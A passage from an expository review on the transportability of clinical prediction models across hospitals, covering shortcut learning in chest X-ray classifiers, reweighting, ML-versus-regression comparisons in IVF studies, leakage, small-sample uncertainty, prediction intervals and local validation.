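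### Measurement, records, definitions and treatment

The probability of an outcome given the predictors, P(Y|X), can differ between hospitals even if the biology is the same, because a model works from recorded values. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes work showing that a model can perform worse at a new site solely because the site measures a predictor with a different pattern of error. In IVF, for example, embryologists can grade the same embryo differently, so a model that uses one laboratory's grades partly learns that laboratory's habits.

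Hospitals also differ in how they assign diagnosis codes, and their record systems may define the same code differently. Ren and colleagues suspect that coding practice accounts for part of the variation between their four hospitals.

Missing values can carry information, since doctors tend to order a blood test when something worries them. A model may learn that patients without a lactate result are usually well. It will then misjudge such patients at a hospital that measures lactate only in intensive care, because a patient on a ward there may be quite ill and still have no result.

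Studies may also define the outcome differently. Some of the IVF studies count a live birth from 22 weeks of pregnancy and others from 28. Some count births per embryo transfer, while others count them over all transfers that follow one round of ovarian stimulation. A probability of 40% means something different under each definition, and a model built for one will look miscalibrated under another.

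Better outcome labels can raise the AUROC of an unchanged model. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. The network's average AUROC over ten findings was 0.829 on new NIH images and 0.893 on images from two hospitals in Hanoi, where five radiologists had agreed on each label. Chapagai and colleagues think the cleaner labels are a likely reason for the difference.

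Treatment changes outcomes. Where doctors prescribe statins readily, fewer people with high cholesterol have heart attacks, so a model from that region will predict too few heart attacks in a region where doctors prescribe fewer statins. Using a successful prediction model can also change outcomes, as Ploddi and colleagues note. If staff act on its warnings and prevent the outcome, patients with high scores do better than predicted, and the model seems to become less accurate.

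### Shortcut learning

A model can also learn a pattern that predicts the outcome in its training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) drew wide attention to this problem in radiology with *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They then trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, using images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both. All the results below come from images not used in training.

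| Trained on | AUROC at NIH | At Mount Sinai | On both sets pooled | In Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' images had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately. The pooled AUROC was higher because pneumonia was much more common in Mount Sinai's images (34.2% were labeled with it) than in the NIH's (1.2%). A rule that ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai patient a higher risk than every NIH patient has an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled set, because in most pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH.

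A network can apply such a rule only if it can tell where an image comes from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other regions were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

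To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The uneven split therefore made the network look much better in internal validation while making it worse at detecting pneumonia elsewhere.

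The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia; the interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Of the three networks in the table, the one trained on both hospitals did best in Indiana. The pooled figure of 0.931 was misleading, but the experiment does not show that adding a hospital made the network worse.

A model trained at a single hospital can still learn to predict a diagnosis partly from the type of scanner used. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the type of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis.

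### Later work on shortcuts

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *When More is Less* that adding a second hospital's data sometimes makes a model worse. Using four public X-ray collections and nine labels, they compared models trained on one hospital's images with models trained on two hospitals' images. They tested each model on both hospitals and measured accuracy separately for four groups, patients with and without the disease at each hospital. In 43% of the comparisons, accuracy in the worst of the four groups fell when the second hospital's images were added to the training data.

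Most of these declines seemed to result from a shortcut. In 37 of 47 cases, accuracy improved for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed from their hospital and worsened for the rest. Resampling the data so that the disease was equally common at both hospitals often helped, but not always. Extra data almost always improved results for an enlarged heart, which is fairly easy to see, but often worsened them for pneumonia, which is harder to see. Worst-group accuracy depends on the threshold for calling an image positive, so it can fall even if the model ranks patients within each hospital as well as before.

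Some shortcuts exist at every hospital, so testing a model at another one may not expose them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is clearly visible on X-rays. A network can therefore "detect" collapsed lungs by finding drains, but patients with drains have already been diagnosed. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite a network with an AUROC of 0.940 for images with drains and 0.770 for images without. They tested a newer model trained on both images and reports and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 compared with 0.812, although the model was still more confident when a drain was present. The comparison is uncertain because software had labelled the drains in patients without a collapsed lung. When Pedersen and colleagues checked five of these patients' images that were labelled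 as having no drain, three of them showed one.

Early models for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays were an extreme case. Researchers often took positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* attributes most of these models' performance to shortcuts and warns that external validation may miss a shortcut present at both sites.

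Across eight findings, Chapagai and colleagues' network ranked patients almost as well at Stanford (average AUROC 0.824) as at the NIH (0.857). But with the thresholds chosen on NIH data, its sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% at the NIH to 0.8% at Stanford, where it detected one of 121 cases. It still ranked those patients well, with an AUROC above 0.82, but almost none of their scores reached the threshold. Epic's second sepsis model had a milder version of the same problem.

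Developers often suggest heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, as a safeguard. If the highlighted area is outside the lungs, a radiologist might suspect a shortcut. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly the heatmaps concentrated on the chest and tested whether this measure helped identify wrong predictions. Adding it to the network's own confidence improved error detection by no more than 0.011 in AUROC at any hospital, and made it worse in Hanoi.

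Changing the training images has worked better. *RoentMod* (2025) describes software that adds a single finding to a real X-ray and leaves the rest unchanged, so that the finding appears without the others that usually accompany it. Training on these images removed most of the shortcuts that the researchers tested for. However, models trained on much larger collections did better on outside data, and the model trained on the edited images tended to miss one finding when another was present.

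### Readmission after psychiatric care

Ren and colleagues' readmission models did worse when moved between hospitals, even though they had neither the millions of parameters of an X-ray network nor as much irrelevant detail to learn from. The models used only age, sex, race, length of stay and whether the patient had a diagnosis of psychosis, mood disorder, anxiety or substance use disorder. They predicted any hospital admission within 30 days of discharge.

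Ren and colleagues used three quarters of each hospital's data for training and the rest for testing, and made sure that no patient was in both the training and test data, even across hospitals. They gave all four hospitals training sets of the same size (1,053 stays) so that a large hospital would not have an advantage. They then built a logistic regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, at each hospital and tested every model at all four. They repeated this 100 times with different training samples.

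The average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV, was 0.661 when a model was tested at its own hospital and 0.616 at another. The drop is modest, but the models were not very accurate even at their own hospitals. Only MGH's model had an AUROC above 0.6 on its own hospital's patients. A random forest from McLean did almost as well on MGH's patients as MGH's own model, so MGH's readmissions may be easier to predict.

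Differences in patient mix were an obvious possible explanation, and Ren and colleagues tried to correct for them by reweighting. To prepare a McLean model for MGH, for example, they pooled the two hospitals' data and fitted a regression that estimates the probability p that a patient with given predictors comes from MGH. They then gave each McLean patient a weight of p/(1 − p) and retrained the model. This gave more weight to McLean's older patients and less to its younger ones, so that the weighted group resembled MGH's patients.

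Reweighting barely improved any of the results and made some worse. It changes how much each type of patient counts in training, but it assumes that patients of the same type have the same risk at both hospitals, which was apparently not true here. Anxiety was associated with 37% lower odds of readmission at MGH but 10% higher odds at McLean. McLean's records contain no information about why the association is reversed at MGH, no matter how its patients are weighted.

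The opposite associations with length of stay could also arise without any difference in P(Y|X). Ren and colleagues suggest that the relation at MGH may be U-shaped, with high risk after both very short and very long stays. If all four hospitals shared such a curve, a straight-line regression could slope down at a hospital with mostly short stays and up at one with longer stays. But median stays were similar, between 5 and 8 days, and reweighting should help in this situation. In simulations described by Ploddi and colleagues, reweighting greatly reduced errors when the model had the wrong shape and made little difference when the shape was right.

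It seems more likely that the hospitals differ in things the models did not include, such as how severe the illness is or what support patients have after discharge. Adding insurance type and three measures of the patient's neighbourhood made almost no difference. Ploddi and colleagues cite a study of sepsis models in which reweighting consistently improved the AUROC, though not always the accuracy of the predicted risks. But reweighting is a remedy for covariate shift, which was only a small part of the problem at the Boston hospitals.

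### Why different algorithms come first on different data

Algorithms rank differently from one dataset to another partly because they make different assumptions. Logistic regression, in its basic form, assumes that each predictor raises or lowers the log-odds of the outcome by a fixed amount per unit, whatever the values of the other predictors. Decision trees split patients into groups at cut-offs, so they can represent a U-shaped risk or a drug that is dangerous only in kidney failure. However, they need more data to do so, and they approximate a straight line poorly because they use steps. In Ren and colleagues' data, replacing logistic regression with a random forest raised the AUROC at MGH from 0.678 to 0.736 but made no clear difference at the other three hospitals. Length of stay also mattered most at MGH, where its relation with risk may have been curved.

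Results also depend on the amount of data. A flexible algorithm can fit real patterns that a simple one misses, but it overfits more easily in a small dataset. According to Shahzad and colleagues, a regression that keeps its coefficients small is hard to outperform when there are only a few hundred outcomes. The 2026 review *Prediction models for progression and outcomes in degenerative cervical myelopathy* covers compression of the spinal cord in the neck. It includes a machine-learning study with 1,032 image measurements and fewer than one outcome for every ten measurements, so overfitting is a serious risk.

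Rankings also depend on how thoroughly researchers tune each algorithm. Most machine-learning methods have settings, such as the depth of a decision tree, that researchers choose by trying many values. In some of the IVF studies, researchers tuned only the algorithm they were proposing. Comparing the best of several tuned algorithms with one untuned regression also favours machine learning. In at least one study, researchers gave every algorithm the same amount of tuning, which makes the comparison fairer.

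Many differences in rank also reflect performance gaps too small to be meaningful. With 200 test patients, 60 of whom have the outcome, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.83. Comparing two algorithms on the same patients is more precise than this interval suggests, because an unusual sample tends to affect both, but a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 in a test of this size could easily reverse with new patients. In one IVF study with far more data, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.794 and logistic regression 0.791, a difference too small to change anyone's choice of treatment.

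In *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models*, Nayak and Panicker (2026) compared five algorithms on three breast cancer datasets. A random forest and a single decision tree tied for first on one dataset, and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats predictors as independent of each other, was the most accurate on the other two. On the smallest dataset, with 114 test patients, naive Bayes classified only one or two more patients correctly than the runners-up. Nayak and Panicker ran three tests between leading algorithms and found no significant differences. The study is weak evidence in any case, because the results for two of the datasets, one of mammograms and the other of cell samples, are almost identical to the second decimal place. In their summary, Nayak and Panicker also name the random forest as the best algorithm for the mammograms, although naive Bayes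 was more accurate.

Some changes in rank reflect real differences between algorithms. In the comparison on ten clinical deterioration tasks, for example, the same algorithm came first on five. To tell a real advantage from luck, researchers need to repeat the tests, tune every algorithm equally and calculate confidence intervals for the differences in performance.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

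People often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for learning algorithms in 1996, to explain why no algorithm can be best everywhere. Under the theorem, any two learning algorithms have the same expected error on cases not in the training data, averaged with equal weight over every possible relation between predictors and outcome.

Suppose three yes-or-no signs define eight types of patient. The training data give the outcome for six types, and an algorithm has to predict it for the other two. There are four possibilities: both types are ill, both are well, only the first is ill, or only the second is ill. Whatever the algorithm predicts, it gets both types right in one of the four possibilities, one type right in two, and neither right in one. Averaged over the four possibilities, every algorithm therefore gets one of the two types right, the same as a coin toss.

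The no-free-lunch theorem concerns an algorithm's average performance over all possible relationships between patients' measurements and their risks. This average gives equal weight to a world in which sepsis risk varies at random between patients with nearly identical vital signs and one in which it rises steadily with fever and heart rate. Real patients with similar measurements usually have similar risks, and an algorithm that uses this pattern could outperform its rivals on every clinical task ever studied without contradicting the theorem.

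The theorem therefore can't show that hospitals need more than one algorithm. It doesn't support using ensembles either, because an ensemble is itself a learning algorithm and the same average applies to it. The theorem also assumes that the relation between predictors and outcome is the same in training and testing, so it doesn't explain why a finished model performs worse at another hospital. Experiments are needed to find out how much the choice of algorithm matters in medicine.

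### Machine learning compared with logistic regression

The best-known comparison of logistic regression and machine learning for clinical prediction is a 2019 review by Christodoulou and colleagues, who collected studies that had applied both to the same problem. In comparisons at high risk of bias, for example because of flawed testing, machine learning had an advantage of 0.34 in the logarithm of AUROC/(1 − AUROC), enough to raise an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.81. In comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference was 0.00. *COVID-19 Prognostic Models* points out that too few of the studies reported calibration for the review to compare it.

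The two approaches can differ on individual datasets even if the average difference is zero, and the review covers methods at least seven years old. In a more recent comparison on a single clinical task, Shahzad and colleagues searched for IVF studies up to October 2026 and found 20 that reported AUROCs for both logistic regression and machine learning on the same data. In the 16 studies they could pool, the best machine-learning model outperformed logistic regression by 0.33 on the logit scale. Where logistic regression scored an AUROC of 0.75, this is a gain of about 0.056 (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.090).

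This gain is almost exactly what Christodoulou and colleagues found in comparisons at high risk of bias, and 13 of the 16 IVF studies are also at high risk, so it may not mean that machine learning has gained an advantage since 2019. The other three studies had a similar average gain of 0.059, but the interval ran from −0.030 to 0.125, so they don't show whether the advantage persists in careful studies.

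The individual results suggest a smaller typical benefit than the pooled figure does. Across the 20 studies, the median gain was 0.028. Most of the large gains came from studies with obvious weaknesses, such as very small test sets or models tested on their own training data. The pooled figure is also based on comparing regression with the best machine-learning model in each study, and the best of several models usually looks good partly by luck. The gain was 0.01 in the only comparison that used patients from a later period.

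A gain of 0.03 might still be worth having if it lasts and the model costs no more to run, but it is small compared with the differences between hospitals for either of Epic's sepsis models. In the IVF studies, the type of algorithm accounted for only 18% of the variation in AUROC between studies. Similarly, Pedersen and colleagues cite tests across four public chest X-ray collections, in which no network design was consistently robust and the data were the main cause of failure.

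## What a validation study can and cannot show

Most of the large gains for machine learning in the IVF studies came from weak tests, and the same weaknesses can inflate the results of any prediction model. Careful researchers can avoid some of these weaknesses, but others remain even in a perfectly conducted study, because any study covers a limited number of patients at particular places and times.

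### Overfitting, leakage and choosing the best model

Overfitting distorts results most when researchers test a model on the same patients they used to build it. In one IVF study that described no split between training and test data, boosted trees had an AUROC of 0.901 and logistic regression had 0.724. Part of that gap is probably due to overfitting, because boosted trees overfit more easily than a regression with a few coefficients.

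Leakage means that a model gets information during development or testing that it would not have in practice. For example, Shahzad and colleagues found an IVF model that was supposedly for use before treatment, but its inputs included the number of embryos transferred, which nobody knows at that point. Its AUROC was 0.846. Models that used only pre-treatment data, such as the woman's age and medical history, averaged 0.715, and models for use just before embryo transfer, when laboratory results are available, averaged 0.790. Nine studies did not state at what point in treatment doctors were supposed to use the model, and these averaged 0.910. This omission was the only feature clearly linked to a higher AUROC after Shahzad and colleagues adjusted for risk of bias and type of validation.

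Other leaks are harder to spot. A woman may have several rounds of treatment, and if some are in the training data and others in the test data, the model is tested on patients it was trained on. The UK's public IVF register is anonymised, so researchers who use it cannot keep each woman's treatments in the same set. Some teams filled in missing values or selected predictors before splitting the dataset, which lets the test patients' data influence the model.

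Comparing many models on one test set and reporting the best also inflates the result. Suppose ten models all have a true AUROC of 0.75, and the test set has 500 patients, 50 of whom have the outcome. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.04. If the ten errors were independent, the best model would score about 0.81 on average. But the models are tested on the same patients, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the best would score about 0.78 on average, which is 0.03 too high. That is as large as the median advantage of machine learning over regression in the IVF studies.

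Five of the 48 IVF studies reused test or validation data to select a model, and one of them tried three ways of dividing its data and kept the one that gave the best results. The usual remedy is nested cross-validation, in which an inner loop chooses the model and its settings and an outer loop tests that choice on patients whose data were not used to make it. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* recommends this as the minimum for a single institution with too little data for a separate test set.

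### Small samples

A small test set gives an imprecise AUROC even if the researchers make no mistakes. When a study reports no interval, Shahzad and colleagues approximate the standard error (SE) from the AUROC, A, the number of patients with the outcome, n₁, and the number without it, n₀:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A), where A is the AUROC, estimates how often two random patients with the outcome both have a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) estimates how often one random patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than both of two random patients without it. For an AUROC of 0.80 in 500 patients, 50 of whom have the outcome, the standard error is 0.0385. The 95% confidence interval is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.0385, or about 0.72 to 0.88, so the model could be mediocre or very good.

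Precision depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, whether that is patients with the outcome or patients without it. Adding 4,500 patients without the outcome would narrow the interval only to 0.73 to 0.87. With 100 events among 1,000 patients, it would be 0.75 to 0.85. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller group. The sample-size calculator *powerROC* (2025) gives a similar answer for one model of death in hospital, where an interval 0.1 wide requires at least 450 patients, including 90 deaths. Several IVF test sets had fewer than 60 patients in total. In *Validation in prediction research*, Steyerberg dismisses independent validation in very small samples as "window-dressing" and prefers cross-validation or bootstrapping (repeatedly drawing new samples from the same patients), which use all the data.

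These intervals treat the model as fixed. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, point out that the developers would have arrived at a somewhat different model if they had happened to recruit different patients. They propose generating many plausible versions of the model, for example by varying its coefficients within their margins of error, and testing each version on the validation sample. The total variance of a performance measure then has two parts:

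total variance = variance between versions of the model + average sampling variance of one version

In the case study, the development sample accounted for only 12% of the total uncertainty in the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0). It accounted for 78% of the uncertainty in the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions have the right spread and below 1 when they are too extreme. A larger validation sample would therefore do little to reduce the total uncertainty about the slope, while a larger development sample would reduce it a lot. This helps developers decide which data to collect next. It matters less to a hospital buying a finished formula, since the hospital will use only that version.

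### One hospital among many

Even if a model passes a large, well-run external test, the result describes one hospital, and the next may be quite different. In *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction*, van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of CRUSADE, a model for patients with angina. Its first external validation found an AUROC of 0.82 (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87). After eight more validations, the average was 0.69 (0.63 to 0.76), with the whole interval below the first one.

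Neither interval says what the tenth hospital should expect. That takes a prediction interval, which covers the likely AUROC at a new site rather than the mean across sites:

confidence interval = mean ± 1.96 × SE

prediction interval = mean ± 1.96 × √(SE² + τ²)

SE is the standard error of the mean, and τ is the standard deviation of the true AUROCs between sites. For CRUSADE, τ was 0.09 and the prediction interval ran from 0.50 (no better than chance) to 0.89 (very good). More validations shrink SE towards zero but do not shrink τ. EuroSCORE, a model of death after heart surgery, has had 83 external validations, so its average AUROC is known quite precisely, but its performance at a new site is still uncertain.

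Van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated τ, the standard deviation of a model's true AUROC across sites, from 1,603 external validations of 469 models for cardiovascular disease. It averaged 0.055, so even if a model's mean AUROC were known exactly, its AUROC at a new site could easily be 0.1 higher or lower. Of the models, 51% had only one external validation. τ cannot be estimated from one result, and with a handful of results the usual methods often estimate it as zero, which makes the prediction interval for a new site far too narrow.

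The average τ can be used to estimate roughly how precisely a single external test predicts a model's AUROC at another hospital. Both hospitals may lie above or below the mean, so the variance of the prediction is SE² + 2τ². For the AUROC of 0.80 with 50 events among 500 patients, the prediction interval is 0.63 to 0.97. Testing an unlimited number of patients at the first hospital would narrow it only to 0.65–0.95. The upper end is unrealistic because few clinical models do that well, and van Leeuwen and colleagues also tried a method that takes the typical AUROC of other models into account. The calculation still shows why testing at a second hospital is usually more informative than testing more patients at the first.

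Recent meta-analyses have begun to report both intervals. The table includes two of these meta-analyses, *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* and *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, as well as a COVID-19 model that Van Calster and colleagues discuss.

| | Results pooled | Mean AUROC (95% confidence interval) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
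| CRUSADE | 9 | 0.69 (0.63–0.76) | 0.50–0.89 |
| Wang model of death from COVID-19 | 24 | 0.77 | 0.63–0.87 |
| Models of prolonged opioid use after surgery | 35 | 0.79 (0.75–0.83) | 0.51–0.93 |
| Models of sepsis in hospital | 34 | 0.91 (0.89–0.93) | 0.66–0.98 |

Each of the upper two rows covers one model tested in different places. The lower two combine different models, so their prediction intervals also reflect differences between models and between study designs. Someone who read only the confidence interval for sepsis would expect an AUROC of about 0.9. At three of the nine hospitals where Lyons and colleagues tested Epic's first sepsis model, the AUROC was below the lower end of the prediction interval.

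### Validation, bias and calibration in the IVF studies

Shahzad and colleagues pooled 39 internal results and nine from a later period or another centre. The average AUROC was 0.814 (95% confidence interval 0.770 to 0.852) internally and 0.756 (0.691 to 0.811) in the later or external data. The difference was not significant (p = 0.11), although a different way of estimating the variation between studies gave p = 0.02. Nine external results are too few to measure the gap precisely, so the non-significant result does not show that there is no gap. Seven studies tested a model on both kinds of data. The AUROC fell in four of them and changed by −0.041 on average, but the interval for this change included zero (−0.134 to 0.033). One model's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.69 at a second hospital, while another's fell only from 0.731 to 0.719.

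The prediction interval for the later or external results was 0.546 to 0.889. For a clinic, this range matters more than the difference between the averages, because it means a newly published IVF model could be nearly useless or very good, even if it is as well tested as these nine.

Shahzad and colleagues assessed the studies with PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging whether a study's design is likely to have biased its results. Its four domains are participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. A study is at low risk of bias only if all four domains are, and at high risk if any one of them is. PROBAST+AI requires researchers to show that they prevented leakage and to repeat every step of model development inside cross-validation or bootstrapping. If they rebalanced the data to make a rare outcome more common, they must recalibrate the model and test it on data with the original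 proportions. They must assess calibration and net benefit as well as the AUROC.

Only one of the 48 studies was at low risk of bias, and it had an AUROC of 0.69. Seven were at unclear risk and 40 were at high risk, 37 of them at least partly because of the analysis. These ratings involve a good deal of judgement, because two further raters agreed with the first author's overall rating for only 59% and 68% of the studies. The further raters were stricter, and 10 of the 11 overall ratings that changed after their review moved towards higher risk.

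Calibration was even harder to judge. Of the 48 studies, 28 reported it in some form, 18 gave numbers and four gave the calibration slope. None checked it within subgroups. This is a serious gap for IVF, where couples may use the predicted percentage to decide whether to pay for treatment.

TRIPOD+AI is a guideline for what researchers should disclose. According to *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, it requires them to separate development from validation, report performance for each, and describe the validation patients. Shahzad and colleagues add that it calls for performance in key subgroups and a discussion of fairness. A report can follow the guideline even if the study is badly biased, but readers will at least be able to see the problem. Only one of the 48 IVF studies released its code.

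### Calibration in six surgical cohorts

An external test can also give a good result because the new hospital happens to resemble the old one. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied patients at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. For patients treated with surgery alone, they used data from each of five hospitals to build models that predict recurrence within five years, then tested those models at the other four. They did the same for patients who also had chemotherapy.

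The researchers measured miscalibration as the average absolute difference between predicted and observed risk. For the Johns Hopkins models, it was below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama but nearly 0.35 in Graz. If the researchers had tested only in Rotterdam and Yokohama, the models would have seemed to work anywhere.

Across all pairs of hospitals, miscalibration rose with the difference between the two hospitals' joint distributions of predictors and outcome, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The rank correlation was 0.614 for surgery alone and 0.738 for surgery with chemotherapy. The p-values (0.004 and below 0.001) are probably too low, because each set of 20 pairs comes from the same five hospitals.

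Much of the effect comes from differences in how common the outcome is. After surgery alone, 22% of patients at Johns Hopkins were free of recurrence at five years, compared with 25% in Rotterdam, 24% in Yokohama and 62% in Graz. A model that has learned the Johns Hopkins rate will predict a rate about 40 percentage points too low in Graz, which is enough to account for an error of 0.35. Among these patients, the difference in this rate predicted miscalibration better than the full comparison of distributions did (correlation 0.803). A hospital choosing between published models could therefore start with those from places where the outcome is about as common as it is locally.

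A model may not be useful even in a dataset similar to the one it was trained on. The Graz model was well calibrated in Cleveland, where recurrence was also relatively rare, but it gave nearly everyone a risk between 20% and 45%. Its net benefit was barely higher than that of treating every patient. Bertsimas and colleagues also weighted the training patients to resemble those in a published meta-analysis. This improved average calibration for seven of the ten sets of training patients but hardly changed how well the models ranked patients by risk.

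### Internal-external cross-validation

Researchers with data from several hospitals can estimate how much performance varies between sites while they are still developing a model. The method, internal-external cross-validation, works as follows:

1. Set aside all the patients from one hospital.
2. Build the model on the other hospitals' patients, including every step that uses the data, such as filling in missing values, selecting predictors and tuning.
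3. Test the model on the hospital set aside, and record its AUROC and calibration.
4. Repeat the first three steps until each hospital has served as the test site.
5. Combine the results in a meta-analysis to obtain the mean, τ and a prediction interval.
6. Build the final model on the patients from all the hospitals.

An ordinary random split puts patients from every hospital in both the training and the test data, so a model can rely on local habits and still perform well. In this design, each test site is new to the model, and the final model uses all the data. The held-out groups can also be countries or databases. Ploddi and colleagues describe a version in which researchers use the held-out results to choose predictors, favouring those that work across groups. The resulting models were more stable, but their AUROC and calibration still varied between populations.

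One limit of the method is that none of the models tested is exactly the final one. Another is that hospitals contributing to the same dataset may share definitions and software, so an outside hospital may differ from them more than they differ from one another. Also, with only a few hospitals, the estimate of τ is rough. The formula Shahzad and colleagues used allows for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger number, 3.18 for five hospitals.

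### Separating similar from dissimilar patients

A model may do worse at a new hospital because the patients there are unfamiliar, or because it fails even on patients like those it was built from. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose a way to distinguish these causes. They first train an autoencoder on patients from the development hospitals. This neural network compresses each patient's data into a few numbers and then reconstructs the original values. It is less accurate for unfamiliar kinds of patient, so the reconstruction error measures how much a new patient differs from the original ones. Developers can share the autoencoder with other hospitals without sharing patient records.

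The analysis then depends on where the model will be used. For continued use at the development hospitals, Azizmalayeri and colleagues weight the external patients to match the original ones and check whether performance recovers. They also examine how quickly performance declines as patients become less similar to the original ones. For use at the new hospital, they compare its similar and dissimilar patients without weighting, because the hospital has to treat both.

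One study tested the effect of matching on data from 10,693 patients at the five largest Dutch centres for catheter-based heart valve replacement. Each hospital in turn served as the external site for a logistic regression that predicted death within 30 days. The model's Brier score was worse externally than internally at four of the hospitals. After matching, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of them but remained at the fourth, Hospital 5. Surgeons there reached the heart through the groin artery in only 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% at the other hospitals.

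At Hospital 4, errors rose gradually with dissimilarity and then sharply in the most dissimilar tenth of patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the development hospitals could keep using the model if software withheld predictions for such patients. This conclusion is more useful than "failed external validation", but the evidence for it is thin. Hospital 4 had about 78 deaths, an average of roughly eight in each tenth of its patients. The Brier score also rises with the death rate, even for a perfectly calibrated model. A model that correctly gives every patient a 3% risk scores 0.029, and the score rises to 0.056 if the

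correct risk is 6%. If dissimilar patients die more often, that explains part of their worse score.

### Can a model ever be "validated"?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a model "validated", for three reasons. First, patients vary between hospitals, even under the same entry criteria. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. For 104 cardiovascular models, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external data, and the narrower range of patients in the new data explained about a third of the drop.

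Measurements also vary. Among 40 clinicians who assessed women with ovarian tumours, the share of patients each recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted.

Finally, patients and medical practice change over time. In Britain and Ireland, the death rate after heart surgery fell from 4.1% to 2.8% between 2001 and 2011, while EuroSCORE's average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so anyone who monitored only the AUROC would have missed that the model was overestimating risk by a growing margin.

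A single external validation therefore shows how a model performed in one setting at one time. Van Calster and colleagues also criticise the criteria that researchers use to declare success, such as an AUROC above 0.7 or a confidence interval that includes the original AUROC. The second criterion perversely favours smaller studies, because their wider intervals are more likely to include the original value. They question journals' demands for an external validation in every paper that presents a new model, because these demands may encourage researchers to report whichever dataset gave a good result. They want more validation across many places and years, and a local test before each hospital adopts a model.

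### External or local validation

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers choose external datasets because they are available, and that these may not resemble the hospitals that will use the model. Many models also depend on how a hospital works, for example on when doctors order tests. They would want an explanation if a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. A model's usefulness also depends on what local staff do with its predictions, which no outside dataset can show.

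Under this proposal, each hospital first tests a model on its own past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording predictions without showing them to staff, and compares the predictions with patients' outcomes. The hospital adjusts the model if necessary, puts it into use and repeats the test at intervals. Software companies already monitor and update machine-learning models in this way.

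External validation is still worth doing. Outside tests exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model, and a hospital that had read them could have avoided the cost of installing and testing it. *From bedside to bench* accepts that no tool is ever fully validated but calls external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond the place that developed it. A hospital's own test also comes only after it has chosen a product, and doesn't show whether a rival would have done better unless the hospital tests that too.

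Small hospitals also lack the data. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital needs 5,000 stays to observe 100 cases. For rarer procedures, even large centres have too few cases. Hospital 5 in the Dutch study was one of the five busiest in the country's registry, yet only about 45 of its 1,672 patients died over the eleven years the dataset covered. By the time it had 100 deaths, the procedure and the patients would probably have changed. Youssef and colleagues reply that even small amounts of local data can help to adapt a model. Small samples can also reveal gross errors. If a model predicts 50 deaths among 1,000 patients and only 20 occur, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But small samples cannot distinguish an AUROC of 0.72 from one of 0.88.

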